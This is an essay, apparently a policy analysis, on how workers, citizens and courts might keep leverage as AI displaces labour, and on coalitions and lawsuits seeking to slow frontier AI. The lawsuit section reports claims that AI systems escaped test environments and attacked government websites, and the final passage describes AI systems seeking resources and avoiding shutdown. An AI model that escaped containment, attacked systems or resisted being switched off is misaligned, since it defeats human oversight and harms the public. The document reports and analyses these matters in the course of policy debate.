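A patient who can no longer argue with a doctor might want a right of appeal, a share in the company that owns the AI system, or a staff union strong enough to keep the doctors employed. A right of appeal depends on the hospital obeying a court, while the union's strength depends on the hospital being unable to run without its members. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, the union would lose that strength, but the court might keep its authority.

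### What the industry's critics want

Breaking up dominant companies, or separating cloud providers from the labs they fund, changes who owns AI. Courts could still order this in an economy without jobs, but it would help most people less, because American judges assess mergers mainly by their effect on consumers, and someone with no income gains little from lower prices. Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. Nearly five years later, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

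Amba Kak of AI Now wants rules that apply before the damage is done. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion to settle accusations that it deliberately designed addictive products that it knew were harmful to children. Kak argued in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that fines and lawsuits come too late to prevent such harm, and that regulation must apply to the business model.

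People don't need a job to have a right to contest decisions, as unemployed Australians showed when they defeated Robodebt. But the right mostly covers decisions about one person at a time. A patient could appeal against a refused operation much more easily than against the hospital's decision to replace its doctors. She would also need the government to keep obeying judges once it no longer needed the public's work.

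A town's power over a data centre comes from its land and electricity supply, so that power would survive a collapse in wages. Towns already bargain without much help from labour, since a data centre employs few people once it is built. But a company can build elsewhere, or ask a higher level of government to overrule the town. The AI Now Institute also values local campaigns over data centres because they get people involved, and its *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* argues that policy will fail unless people build power from below. Many safety researchers have their own reasons for wanting to delay the training of more powerful AI, and blocking a data centre can do that.

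Public ownership of computing would give the public some of the income from AI and let researchers work without a company's permission. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a national supercomputer, along with its code and details of its data. It was much weaker than the leading commercial models. Public computing would matter more if wages collapsed, because most income would then go to whoever owned the computers.

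### Bargaining over work and data

Turkopticon, an organisation of Mechanical Turk workers, has joined other groups in asking Congress to protect data workers' wages and right to organise. Its lead organiser is also a DAIR fellow. Collective bargaining over work is the remedy that most clearly fails if labour loses its value.

Workers can win lasting concessions if they bargain before machines replace them. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on America's west coast accepted new machinery in return for about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The union got this deal because employers still needed its consent. Shipping containers later eliminated most of the jobs.

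In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) want people to bargain over information as well. Information can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They expect AI to make this worse because it extracts more value from whatever is public, and people with a lot of capital are in the best position to use the results.

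Suppose 20 newspapers cover the same region. An AI company could earn $10 million from all their archives, or $9 million from any one of them. If the papers sell separately, they will undercut one another until the price is close to nothing. If they sell only as a group, the company must choose between earning $10 million and earning nothing. Splitting the $10 million evenly with the company would give the papers $5 million, or $250,000 each.

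Competing newspapers that agree on a price for their data may be breaking antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create a "safe harbor" for groups that bargain together. These groups could also negotiate over how companies use the data and what they must report about it. Vincent and colleagues warn that without such groups there could be a "capital singularity", in which investors keep pooling their money under a few human or AI decision-makers. The winners would tend to be reckless, because anyone who stopped to worry about safety would have fallen behind. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that organised workers could form an unhealthy cartel too.

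This kind of bargaining could outlast paid work where AI still needs data that only people can provide. A system that can do a reporter's job can also write the reporter's articles, but a true record of how patients responded to a new drug requires patients. The leverage would probably be modest, because a company usually needs only a sample of people and can choose whom to ask.

### What Kulveit and colleagues want

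Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence before it disappears, including how well democratic processes affect policy. Political scientists have already tried this. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the American government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of rich people and interest groups, they reported in 2014 that average citizens had almost no influence. Other researchers replied that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of these questions, and that the middle class got its way on nearly half of the rest. If researchers cannot agree on how much influence people had before AI, it will be hard to tell whether AI has reduced it. Measuring influence also doesn't restrain anyone, though it could reveal that other remedies were failing.

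Kulveit and colleagues would restrict AI systems' autonomy, ownership of assets and participation in markets. These limits don't depend on the value of human labour. But a person could easily get around a ban on AI ownership by owning the assets on paper and letting an AI system make every decision. The ban also wouldn't address ownership concentrated among a few people.

Kulveit and colleagues would tax AI revenue progressively, partly to redistribute it and partly to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. (A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies usually charge by the token.) Revenue would grow as work moved from people to machines, but the tax would raise little at present. The US government collects more than $4 trillion a year from individual income and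 payroll taxes. At its third-quarter sales rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would pay $6.8 billion under a 10% sales tax, less than 0.2% of what those taxes bring in.

They also want democratic processes that are faster and more representative. These could work even if citizens' labour gave them no leverage, provided governments acted on the results. In France, 150 citizens chosen by lot drew up 149 climate proposals in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but the citizens later rated the government's handling of them 3.3 out of 10. A similar assembly in Ireland recommended legalising abortion, and the government put the question to a referendum, which passed in 2018. Both governments needed their citizens' work and taxes, yet only one assembly clearly got what it asked for.

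### Depending on the state

Taxing AI and paying everyone an income would make up for lost wages but, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, would shift the burden from the economy to the state. Unlike a worker who dislikes her employer, someone who lives on a state payment can't look for another payer. The government would save money by cutting the payment, and would risk only the recipient's anger.

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half because of a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Walker, by then unpopular, dropped his re-election campaign in 2018. His successor had promised full payments, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000, far below what the old formula would have given. Alaskans could not protect the payment by changing governors, even though the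 state still needed their work.

Pensioners are the best evidence against the burden-shifting objection. Many of them live almost entirely on state payments and do no paid work, but politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions because so many pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners used to work, and that today's workers expect to become pensioners. Franklin Roosevelt made American workers pay contributions so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". People who had never had a job could not claim to have earned their payments this way.

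State-owned computing could make the problem worse, because a government with its own income needs taxpayers even less. Norway has largely avoided this problem with its oil, probably because it was a stable democracy long before it found any in 1969. If so, countries should set up public AI funds while governments still need workers' taxes. Giving people assets of their own would also help, since taking someone's property normally requires more than a budget vote. But the owners would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights.

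### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI models to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

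The subscribers may struggle to prove that an agreement exists, because companies do not break the law just by expressing similar views. An actual agreement to slow down would be at much greater legal risk. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had agreed not to compete on price because, they argued, cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. Critics of the industry want the same antitrust law enforced more strictly.

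*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, compares the labs' position to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave and catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and will settle for a hare only if he doubts the others will stay.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a lab, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down is worth nothing if any rival keeps racing. The lab should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that all its rivals will. If each rival is 85% likely to keep its word, slowing down makes sense with one rival but not with four, because the chance that all four keep their word is only 0.85⁴, or 52%. An antitrust policy that turned two labs into five could therefore ruin a voluntary slowdown even if it were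 legal.

Landemore and Tang think labs and governments could trust one another if someone independent verified what each was doing. Evaluators hired by the labs cannot reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments.

The White House offered a different solution in a voluntary accord, which AI executives signed on 29 September. It approves regular meetings between their companies to set safety standards. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) calls this a "soft antitrust waiver", but notes that President Trump had earlier threatened to prosecute or regulate companies that tried to slow AI down. The day after the signing, the head of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency was investigating several of the companies. The administration could therefore permit the coordination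 it likes and punish the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up their own standards body, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Austin objects that nobody would oversee the new body, whereas a government agency oversees the stockbrokers' regulator.

A law that required every lab to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying the law, not making a private agreement. Congress could also exempt the labs from antitrust law, as it did labour unions in 1914. Vincent and colleagues want a similar exemption for people who sell information. Critics of the industry have good reason to be warier of exempting the labs, because companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices.

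### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest alliance so far formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. According to Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the think tank behind the declaration works on extreme risks from technology and wrote the preamble for a meeting in New Orleans that January. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people in most jobs and decisions, which would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The warning covers both the critics' fear of powerful owners and Kulveit's fear of losing control to AI.

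The declaration's demands come from both sides too. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. It also opposes AI monopolies, legal personhood for AI, and any rule that would let companies blame an AI system for harm they caused.

The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the union federation AFL-CIO endorsed it alongside safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor signed, as did David Krueger and Deger Turan, two of Kulveit's co-authors.

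AI Now, Data & Society and DAIR were not on the list of endorsers in May 2026, although Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder, was. One reason may be that the declaration calls for people to share AI's benefits broadly but does not say how, and does not mention unions, collective bargaining or the people who label data. Another may be the Future of Life Institute's reputation. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism", a way of thinking that Gebru has criticised for years from the opposite direction.

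One of the three institutes, Data & Society, signed a narrower letter. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), unions and other groups ask for national protections against the harm employers can do with AI, and want states to remain free to go further. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. AI Now and DAIR are not listed as signatories.

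### The Assembly and the lawsuit

AI Now has built a coalition of its own. In July 2025 it helped organise the People's AI Action Plan, a rival to the White House's AI plan. More than 90 unions, environmental groups and consumer organisations supported the People's plan, according to AI Now's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. The teachers' federation also belongs to this coalition.

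The People's AI Assembly, which AI Now held in New York in October 2026 with the media organisation More Perfect Union, had a similar character. Its best-known speakers included Mayor Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan and the writers Karen Hao and Naomi Klein, all known critics of corporate power. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein described the resistance to AI as "really a resistance to oligarch power". Her co-author Astra Taylor added that if the AI boom ends in a crash, people should demand better public services, as they did during the Depression.

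Some activists openly reject an alliance with people who fear extinction. Two weeks before the Assembly, New York's city council held a hearing on AI after warnings that the technology "could kill us all". In its invitation to the hearing, *Rally* (2026), the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America urged people to demand protection from "real harms, right now" instead. The chapter complained that a media firestorm over such warnings had prompted the hearing, even though the council already had useful bills it could pass.

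Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has gone furthest in combining the two sets of concerns. On 12 November 2026 it joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI had all endorsed the declaration.

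The plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking California's law against unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They cite AI systems that have escaped test environments and attacked government websites, and they quote statements by Amodei and Musk that AI could destroy civilisation. Even if Gebru is right that such warnings are marketing, a company that tells investors its product might kill everyone makes it easier to argue in court that it knew of the danger.

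The suit faces serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs under the unfair practices law must show that they have lost money or property, and the worst harm they describe has not happened. California's supreme court made this easier to show in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it had to spend responding to the practice. A judge might still hesitate to freeze a whole industry, and an order would not bind Chinese labs. But if the plaintiffs won, the companies could all stop at once without making an agreement that breaks competition law.

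State governments have made more limited requests. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. In October eight other states sued OpenAI to stop it from building AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values.

| Organisation | Declaration | Letter on workers | Suit to halt development |
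|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | No | No | No |
| DAIR | No | No | No |
| Data & Society | No | Yes | No |
| American Federation of Teachers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public Citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Scholars who connect AI ethics and AI safety

Academics have tried to join the two fields for years. In a 2025 review of 383 AI safety papers, Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found that much of the research deals with practical faults in existing systems, such as models that fail on unusual inputs. They argue that tying the whole field to extinction puts off researchers who could contribute. Vincent and colleagues take a more political approach. They cite *Gradual Disempowerment* alongside economists' work on AI, and ask AI safety advocates to fund collective bargaining because it would stop the least cautious companies from taking over.

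The best figures on the division between AI ethics and AI safety come from Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who examined 6,442 papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Some of this separation would occur by chance. If one field had four times as many researchers as the other and people chose partners at random, 68% of pairs would come from the same field. The study covers only technical conferences, so it leaves out most of the lawyers, sociologists and economists who study how AI shifts power.

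Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas is part of the problem. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off.
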